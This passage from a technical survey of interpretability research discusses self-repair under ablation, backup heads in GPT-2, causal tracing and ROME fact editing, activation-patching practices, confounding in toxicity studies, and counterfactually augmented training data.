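| Rule for f | 0 if x = u, otherwise u | −x |
| y in the ordinary run | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| y with x set to 0 and f recomputed | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| y with x set to 0 and f kept at its original value | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Total effect of setting x to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect of setting x to 0 | −3 | −3 |

The effects of x are the same in both columns, but the mechanisms differ. Under self-repair, x supplies the whole output of 3, and f supplies it when x is missing. Under erasure, f cancels whatever x contributes, so x never influences the output. We can tell the two apart only by looking at f in the ordinary run, where it is 0 under self-repair and −3 under erasure.

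Both patterns appeared in the 7-billion-parameter model. McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the top-ranked token, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated.

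### How much the later layers restore

For every prompt and ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues summed the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and called the total the compensatory effect. When they ablated attention layer 23, a straight line fitted to the layer's direct effects and the compensatory effects accounted for 92 per cent of the variance across prompts.

That figure measures how predictable the compensation is, while the slope of the line measures its size. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 2 logits would appear to contribute only 0.6 when ablated. The relationship does not hold at either end of the network. Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, and too few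 layers follow the last ones to compensate for their removal.

The name "Hydra effect" doesn't fit the 92 per cent figure very well, because the best-predicted case is mostly reduced erasure. The compensation shifts with depth from attention layers to MLP layers, and by layer 23 nearly all of it comes from MLP layers that suppress the answer less than before. The study covers only one model and one kind of prompt. Because it measures only the answer's logit, it can't show whether the later layers also replace other information that the ablated layer would have passed on.

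### Why networks repair themselves

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already seen this behaviour in GPT-2. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues saw it in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by itself, which would reward robustness.

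In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the mechanisms behind self-repair. They ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, in several model families, and used general training text instead of factual prompts. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

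Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no single mechanism is likely to explain it, and they describe two that contribute.

One is the normalisation factor that the derivation above held fixed. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S is the factor before ablation and S′ the factor after, then for a head with nothing downstream except the normalisation

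change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has responded to its removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough, because fractions of a small direct effect can take extreme values.

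The other mechanism is reduced erasure, which Rushing and Nanda traced to individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In the cases they examined, a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron compensated for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

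Rushing and Nanda also consider a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer corrects whatever error remains in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. If one head fails to correct an error, the error stays in the stream and a later head corrects it. They found that some heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as one would expect if that output also indicated that the error had been corrected. However, some basic kinds of head don't appear to be repaired at all, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

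Some self-repair may be a by-product of ablation. An ablated network can enter internal states that no real input produces, and the rescaling effect comes from how normalisation is calculated. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against zero ablation, which disturbs the scale most, and suggest freezing the normalisation factor while ablating.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Self-repair raises an old problem in the philosophy of causation. In David Lewis's counterfactual theory, one event causally depends on another if it would occur with the other and not without it. Ablation checks for this kind of dependence. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research has adopted the theory along with its known failures.

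A standard counterexample has two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. In one version, which philosophers call overdetermination, the rocks hit together and either would have been enough to shatter the bottle. The shattering depends on neither throw alone, so neither counts as a cause under the test. In another version, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Her throw caused the break, but without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead. The self-repair column of the toy model has the same structure as preemption, with x as Suzy and f as Billy.

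If a backup is perfect, as in the toy model, ablating the primary cause changes nothing, so ablating components one at a time misses both. Mueller says that in cases of preemption this method will find the primary cause and miss the backup, but that is right only when the backup is imperfect. In the middle layers of McGrath and colleagues' model, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the loss, so a primary cause there would still show up, but at less than a third of its true size. Rushing and Nanda think this is often good enough for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and remain visible even after a large reduction. Borderline components may still end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

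Mueller argues that the all-or-nothing stories apply to neural networks even though effects in networks vary by degree, because researchers usually measure continuous effects and then keep only the components above a cut-off. He adds that missing even a few components could matter, since networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic.

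He also concedes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, each usually has a measurable effect. McGrath and colleagues, and the GPT-2 work described below, provided better evidence for preemption.

### Effects that do not chain together

Mueller's other problem is that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A having any effect on C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

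A chain from A to B to C is safe if everything from A to C passes through B, and changing A can set B to any of its values. In a network, the entire residual stream may be such a bottleneck, but a single neuron or head rarely is, because information can take many routes around it. An arrow in a circuit diagram should therefore be read only as a claim about the two components it connects.

In practice, it is hard to decide which components belong in an explanation, because keeping only those that affect the final output may leave out the ones that explain how an important intermediate result arose. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier circuit for this task contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led into that feature. When Mueller ran the search again with the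 feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's prediction, he found features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

Including every local cause would make the explanation unreadable, and some of the causes Mueller found were specific to the data, such as features for numbers inside citations. He recommends searching with more varied inputs, then testing the explanation on held-out data that differs from the original in controlled ways. He also recommends both ablating components where they are active and activating them where they are normally inactive, for the same reason that researchers combine noising with denoising.

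### A circuit with backup heads

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues studied how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is the indirect object, Mary. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56. The model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

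They traced the behaviour backwards from the logits and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads. It carries out roughly this procedure:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Previous token heads and induction heads reach the same result by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name (S stands for subject).
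3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name that the name movers copy. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads limit the model's loss when it is confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues checked whether they had found all the name movers by knocking out the three they knew of, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had a larger direct effect on the answer after the knockout than before, and the researchers labelled the top eight "backup name movers". Only four of these closely resembled the original name movers.

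Backups are hard to detect with the usual test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside it. The full 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference, but a simpler circuit with no backups or negative name movers came closer, within 0.1. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The simpler circuit failed this more easily because it lacked the model's backups. But the 26-head circuit also failed when the researchers searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove. The gap between the circuit and the model then reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

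The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict an error. Since it works by detecting repetition, repeating the correct name as well should disrupt it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23 per cent of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated the other name instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

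### Pinning the components downstream

In the story of the rocks, we can recover Suzy's role by asking what would have happened if she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still missed, as it actually did. Work on actual causality, the study of what caused a particular event, calls a fact held fixed in this way a witness. In *Slaying the Hydra*, published in October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They patch a set of components M and pin a set of downstream components W, the witnesses, to the values they had on the original prompt. With x as the clean prompt and x′ as the corrupted one, the witness-informed effect in the noising direction is

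Y(x, M(x), W(x)) − Y(x, M(x′), W(x))

The first term is the ordinary output. In the second, M takes its corrupted value while W keeps its original value. In the self-repair example with u = 3, patching x to 0 without pinning f gives an effect of 3 − 3 = 0. Pinning f at its original value of 0 gives 3 − 0 = 3, which is the full effect of x.

This resembles the direct effect that McGrath and colleagues measured. The two differ only in sign if W contains every downstream component, and if W is empty, this is ordinary noising. However, pinning every downstream component can be misleading. S-inhibition heads work by changing what the name movers attend to, so pinning the name movers would hide most of the S-inhibition heads' effect. Pinning also gives an effect of 3 in the erasure example, where x has no influence on the output.

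Since researchers seldom know which witnesses to pin, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices. In the GPT-2 circuit this reverses the ranking of the two groups of heads:

| | Without pinning | With pinning, averaged over witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Primary name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues read the first column as preemption, in which the backups obscure the role of the primary heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, complicates this reading. It measured interactions among the same heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) scored 2.575 under denoising but only 0.294 under noising, so something in the intact network hides most of its contribution. But three of the four backups that most resemble name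 movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated.

Some other backups responded. Head 10.2 raised the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers were removed, and head 11.2 went from lowering it by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, changed most, from lowering the logit difference by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27. Much of the repair in this circuit therefore seems to be reduced suppression, as it was at layer 23 of McGrath and colleagues' model. Pinning can freeze the negative name movers as well as the backups, so the increase from 0.14 to 1.16 doesn't show how much of the masking the backups caused.

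*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also shows that effects can fail to add up across groups of heads. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit push towards the correct name while the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

The size of these interactions depends on the counterfactual prompt. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51 in GPT-2 small and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A counterfactual prompt very similar to the original can therefore make large interactions seem negligible.

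### Tests on larger models

Testing every combination of heads and witnesses is impossible in a large model. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore introduces JuntaLearner, which learns to rank heads. It patches sampled sets of heads and favours the sets whose removal does the most damage. In most settings, the sets start large and shrink during training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks for each model, including the indirect object task, two-digit addition and subject–verb agreement.

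"Kill" measures how much of the task performance disappears after patching the circuit, and faithfulness measures how much remains after patching everything else. "Net" is the damage to the target task minus the average damage to other tasks. Each score is an average over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small ones, and cannot exceed 1.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
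| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Best gradient-based approximation | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than patching heads one at a time, although it was designed to find heads that method misses. The first row shows better results, but it uses the best-scoring setting for each task and measure, which favours JuntaLearner. The clearest practical gain is speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training on the slowest task took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was slower than exact patching.

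These results give little support to pinning in particular. The standard setting for each of the three models pins no witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' analysis of their training runs suggests that pinning every eligible head lowers all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improves the net score but lowers the kill and faithfulness scores. Starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them helped on all three models, probably because a set that includes both a primary head and its backup reveals their joint effect without pinning.

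Vaidyanathan and colleagues can't yet explain why pinning helps in one model and not in others. They also note that their main experiments cover only attention heads. This is a serious limitation for a study of self-repair, because much of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured came from MLP layers.

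## Tracing a fact and editing it: whether a large effect shows where to intervene

Restoring one activation can bring back an answer that a model had lost. Researchers have tested whether that activation is also a good place to change the answer, most thoroughly for facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, then rewrote single facts by changing one matrix in the region they had found. The edits worked, but a later study found that the traces did not predict which layers were good to edit.

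### Three runs of one prompt

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
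3. In the restored run, the noise stays but one activation gets its clean value back.

If o is the correct answer and h is the restored activation, then

indirect effect of h = P(o with noise and h restored) − P(o with noise)

The average indirect effect is the mean of this quantity over many prompts. It is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the noised prompt as the base input and the clean prompt as the counterfactual input.

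Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.6 points. Restoring the residual stream at a single place, around layer 15 of 48 and at the last token of the subject, raised the probability by 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. This early site was the new discovery. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there.

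The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result does not show which of those layers produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring one layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, this had an effect of up to 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers.

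A further test restored an early state but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The lowest layers lost their effect, while higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLP layers in between therefore seem to turn information about who or what the subject is into information about its properties. Some facts did not fit the pattern, such as the location of Mitsubishi Electric, where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last word of the name.

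From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject while processing its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

To test the proposal, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k\* is the vector that enters W when the model reads the last token of the subject, averaged over several preceding texts. The value v\* is an output vector that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris". ROME finds v\* by optimisation, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". It then replaces W with

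W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C is a matrix estimated from Wikipedia text that describes the keys W usually receives. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. Among all matrices with that property, this one disturbs the existing memories least, as measured by squared error.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from Counterfact, a dataset they compiled for this purpose. The first two columns below give the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The third gives the percentage in which it still preferred the old answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

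| GPT-2 XL | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that applied the new fact to paraphrases without also changing the model's answers about many other subjects. When Meng and colleagues tried it at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, with generalisation peaking at layer 18. They took this match with the causal traces as evidence that they had understood where and how the model stores facts.

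### Do the traces predict which edits succeed?

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made it fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They mainly used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 Counterfact statements that it completed correctly. ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default, a choice based on average traces, but the traces of many individual facts peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If a trace shows where to edit, facts with strong traces at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there than facts with weak ones.

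Hase and colleagues restored five MLP layers at a time and expressed the tracing effect as a fraction of the probability lost to noise. They edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and calculated a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, which is weak and in the opposite direction to the one expected. At most other layers it was near zero. A regression analysis then estimated how much of the variance in edit success could be predicted from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both.

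| Edit and measure of success | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, new answer | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| ROME, new answer to paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| ROME, erasing the old answer | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning five layers, correct answer despite noise | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

The 94.7 per cent in the first row overstates how much the choice of layer matters, because most of the variance explained by layer is the difference between the last layer and all the others. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, where the published error figures imply that edits nearly always failed.

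Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for the tracing effect to predict. The paraphrase row suggests that this is not the reason for the null result, because the choice of layer leaves most of the variance there unexplained and the tracing effect still explains only 2.4 points more.

The last row is the most favourable case. Hase and colleagues designed it to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible by training the model to give the correct answer even when its input contains the noise. The tracing effect still added only about 3 points. The overall result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, localisation by zero ablation, and the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

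### Why restoring and editing come apart

A toy model shows how a trace can be correct without helping to choose which layer to edit. Suppose three layers each add to the logits, and only layer 2 recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, adding 3 to "Seattle". Noise on the subject removes that contribution. Restoring layer 2 brings it back, and restoring layer 1 or 3 does nothing, so the tracing effects are 0, 3 and 0. If one layer is then edited so that it also adds 8 to "Paris" whenever the Space Needle is mentioned, "Paris" leads "Seattle" by 5, whichever layer is edited.

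Tracing measures which activations carry the difference between two inputs under the existing weights. Editing creates a new signal, and an edit succeeds wherever later layers can use that signal and it is strong enough to override the old one. Even an edit that suppresses an answer can be made away from where the model recalls it. In the toy model, an edit to layer 3 could subtract 8 from "Seattle" while layer 2 still added 3.

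Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit to one layer may override what five or ten others have contributed. They find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which suggests that where information enters the stream should matter.

Hase and colleagues also defend causal tracing as a way to find where representations contain factual information, which they say is a different question from where to edit. The traces were useful for choosing which token to edit, because ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other positions. They add that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence for this too.

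Another defence comes from Meng and colleagues' conjecture in the original paper that any middle MLP layer can store any fact. If so, we should expect edits to succeed at many layers, wherever a particular fact happens to be. This fits much of the new result, but ROME's rewrite scores were also high at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, well outside the middle, so the conjecture can't explain all of it. The result means that a successful edit can't confirm a trace, because an edit in the "wrong" layer would usually have succeeded too.

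GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are now old and small, but later editing methods inherited the assumption that a large tracing effect shows where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested ROME and three successors, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, and describes all four as building on the tracing result. It repeated the trace on a toy model with two layers and edited the first MLP layer because it scored higher. Choosing a layer this way had failed in GPT-J. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) measured editing success directly, by applying ROME layer by layer to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, and to one kind in the transformer Pythia-2.8b.

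### Noise or a matched replacement

The traces also depend on how one corrupts the prompt. Meng and colleagues got similar patterns with several kinds of noise, but they did not compare adding noise with substituting a different subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023) made that comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using 145 pairs of factual prompts with the same number of tokens. For the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the corrupted prompt was either the same text with noise on the subject or "The Colosseum is in".

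In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible with matched replacement. Across the settings tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

Noise destroys nearly all the model's information about the subject, including that it is a building in Europe. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, which is also a building in Europe, preserves that information, so patching mostly measures what distinguishes Paris from Rome. This difference between the two contrasts may explain part of the gap. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also breaks the model's ordinary mechanisms by producing activations unlike those of real text.

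Their evidence for this comes from the circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads steer the attention of the name movers. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a matched replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Under noise, they attended almost equally to the correct name (0.26) and the other name (0.21).

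Noise does not always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J added or subtracted numbers, the peak from matched replacement was up to four times as sharp, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda still recommend matched replacement whenever a suitable one exists, because both prompts are then ordinary text. Hase and colleagues localised facts with noise and with zero ablation, so their null result does not directly apply to traces made with matched replacement.

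The results of patching also depend on which tokens are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in the indirect object task, patching missed at least two of the three name movers. When they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence, most versions of the method found all three.

### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with the logit difference between the correct and the wrong answer, and again the picture changed. They added up the MLP effects at the last subject token and divided by the sum at the middle subject tokens:

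| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect as a change in probability. By that method, the last subject token matters more than the middle ones, but it matters less than they do if the effect of the same noise is measured by logit difference.

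Probability is a nonlinear function of the logits, so components that contribute equally to the logits can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose that only two answers are possible and a component adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference starts at −4, the probability of the correct answer rises from 1.8 to 11.9 per cent, a gain of 10 points. If it starts at −1, the probability rises from 27 to 73 per cent, a gain of 46 points. Measuring effects by probability therefore gives higher scores to components that push the correct answer past 50 per cent.

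Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the answer. After the matched replacement in the indirect object task, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. Probability therefore missed one of the two negative name movers, while logit difference detected both. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for this reason. It also ignores components that raise the logits of all names equally and so do not help the model choose between them.

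Restoring several layers together, as Meng and colleagues did with the MLP outputs, also sharpened the peak. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers may compute something together that none computes alone, so a peak "at layer 17" from a ten-layer window describes the whole window. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first.

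### When the topic affects both the component and the output

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) argue in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* that the topic of a conversation can confound the search for components that make a model's replies toxic. For instance, political prompts may both activate certain components and lead to more toxic replies.

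Suppose a component is active on 90 of 100 political prompts and 10 of 100 gardening prompts. The model gives a toxic reply to 20 per cent of the political prompts and 2 per cent of the gardening ones, whether or not the component is active. Of the replies given while the component is active, 18.2 per cent are toxic, compared with 3.8 per cent of the rest. The component makes no difference within either topic, even though the combined figures make it seem to matter a great deal.

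Overwriting the component would reveal this, because the replies would not change. Confounding in the strict sense therefore affects estimates from recorded activations, not exact patching on a fixed prompt. Fotouhi and colleagues also criticise patching studies for ignoring topic. This criticism applies if the two prompts in a pair differ in topic as well as toxicity, because a patch then transfers both. Choosing pairs on the same topic fixes this.

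Their own method runs each prompt once, records the activations without overwriting any, and estimates the indirect effect of each MLP layer by giving some prompts more weight than others. The weights are as even as possible while making topic and question uncorrelated in the weighted data. This weighting is a standard technique for medical and economic data.

Fotouhi and colleagues applied it to two small language models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini, which completed prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection. GPT-4 labelled 7.5 per cent of Bloomz's replies and 5.2 per cent of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. After the adjustment for topic, the estimated effects varied less between layers, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity appeared less localised.

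Fotouhi and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the result seems tentative. They divided the prompts into only three topics, and the rates of toxicity differed little between them (8.7, 6.6 and 7.5 per cent for Bloomz). The method also assumes that any question could occur with any activation, but a network's activations depend entirely on its input. They compressed the questions and activations to 25 dimensions each to reduce this problem, but this does not remove it. They left for future work a test of whether ablating the layers they had identified reduces toxicity.

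### From written to spoken facts

If tracing finds the mechanism a model uses to recall a fact, the same mechanism might operate when the question is asked in another form. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* using SpiritLM, which accepts both text and speech. Its developers further trained Llama 2, a text-only model, on sequences that mix text tokens and speech tokens. Each speech token stands for a short stretch of sound.

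Modica and colleagues used a speech synthesiser to turn Meng and colleagues' factual prompts into audio. To check the audio, they had a speech recogniser transcribe it, and it got 19 per cent of the words wrong. They consider this good given how many of the words are proper names. They kept prompts that SpiritLM answered correctly or nearly so, and report traces over 754 prompts. For the spoken prompts, they used an alignment program to locate the subject in the recording so that they could add noise to the right speech tokens. SpiritLM answered in text whether the prompt was spoken or written.

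With written prompts, the traces in SpiritLM were nearly identical to those in Llama 2, with strong effects at the subject tokens and at the end of the prompt, so training on speech had left the text mechanism intact. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained around the subject in the MLP and attention layers. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism carries over to speech only partly. They suspect that the model represents the two kinds of input differently, but they can't rule out noise in the experiment or errors in matching speech tokens to words.

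The size of the drop is also hard to interpret because the indirect effect is measured as a difference in probability, not as a fraction of the total effect. If SpiritLM assigns lower probability to its answers when the question is spoken, noise can remove less probability, and every indirect effect shrinks even if the same components are responsible. A spoken word also takes up many speech tokens, so restoring one speech token probably restores less of the subject than restoring one text token. Dividing by the total effect and restoring all of a word's speech tokens together would help to distinguish a weaker mechanism from a less sensitive measurement.

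## Counterfactual training examples: whether minimally edited inputs improve generalisation

In a patching experiment, two prompts that differ in one respect help show which components carry the effect of that difference. Such pairs can also serve as training data. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews in which most horror films do badly may learn to count the word "horror" against a film, and then misjudge a favourable review of a horror film. If every review is paired with an edited copy that reverses the verdict but keeps any mention of "horror", the word no longer predicts the verdict, so the classifier gains nothing by relying on it.

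Counterfactually augmented data pairs training examples with minimally edited versions of them. In some experiments, training on this data clearly helped models on unfamiliar inputs. In others, the same number of ordinary examples worked just as well, and sometimes the edits introduced new spurious features.

### Editing film reviews and sentence pairs

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to write counterfactual versions of about 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half of them positive. The workers had to revise each review so that the opposite sentiment label applied, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessary. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put scare quotes around praise to suggest sarcasm, or changed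 "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

The researchers then trained several classifiers, and the table gives the accuracy of two of them in per cent. The Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network, learned only from these reviews, while BERT had already learned from a large body of general text.

| Training data | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
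|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones, so it must have relied heavily on words that the workers did not change. BERT's accuracy fell much less. A simple linear classifier gave large weights to "horror" and "romantic" when trained on either the original or the edited reviews alone, but not when trained on both.

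High accuracy on edited reviews is weak evidence of generalisation, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews under the same instructions. Edited text also has a recognisable style, which let BERT tell edited reviews from originals with 77 per cent accuracy. Unedited Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews provide better evidence. BERT scored higher on all three after training on the mixed data than after training on 3,400 original reviews: 85.1 against 80.0 per cent on Amazon, 82.9 against 79.3 on tweets, and 89.4 against 85.3 on Yelp. Across five kinds of classifier and these three test sets, training on the mixed data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

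Kaushik and colleagues also edited data for natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers edited the premise and the hypothesis separately to fit each of the other two labels, so every original pair produced four edited ones.

In ordinary data for this task, the wording of the hypotheses is known to contain clues to the answer, left by the people who wrote them. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis, which isn't enough to determine the answer, still gets 69 per cent right. After training only on edited pairs, such a classifier got 32 per cent, no better than chance, because the edits had removed the clues. This paper reports no out-of-domain test for inference, so it doesn't show whether the edits help a model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis on text from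 elsewhere.

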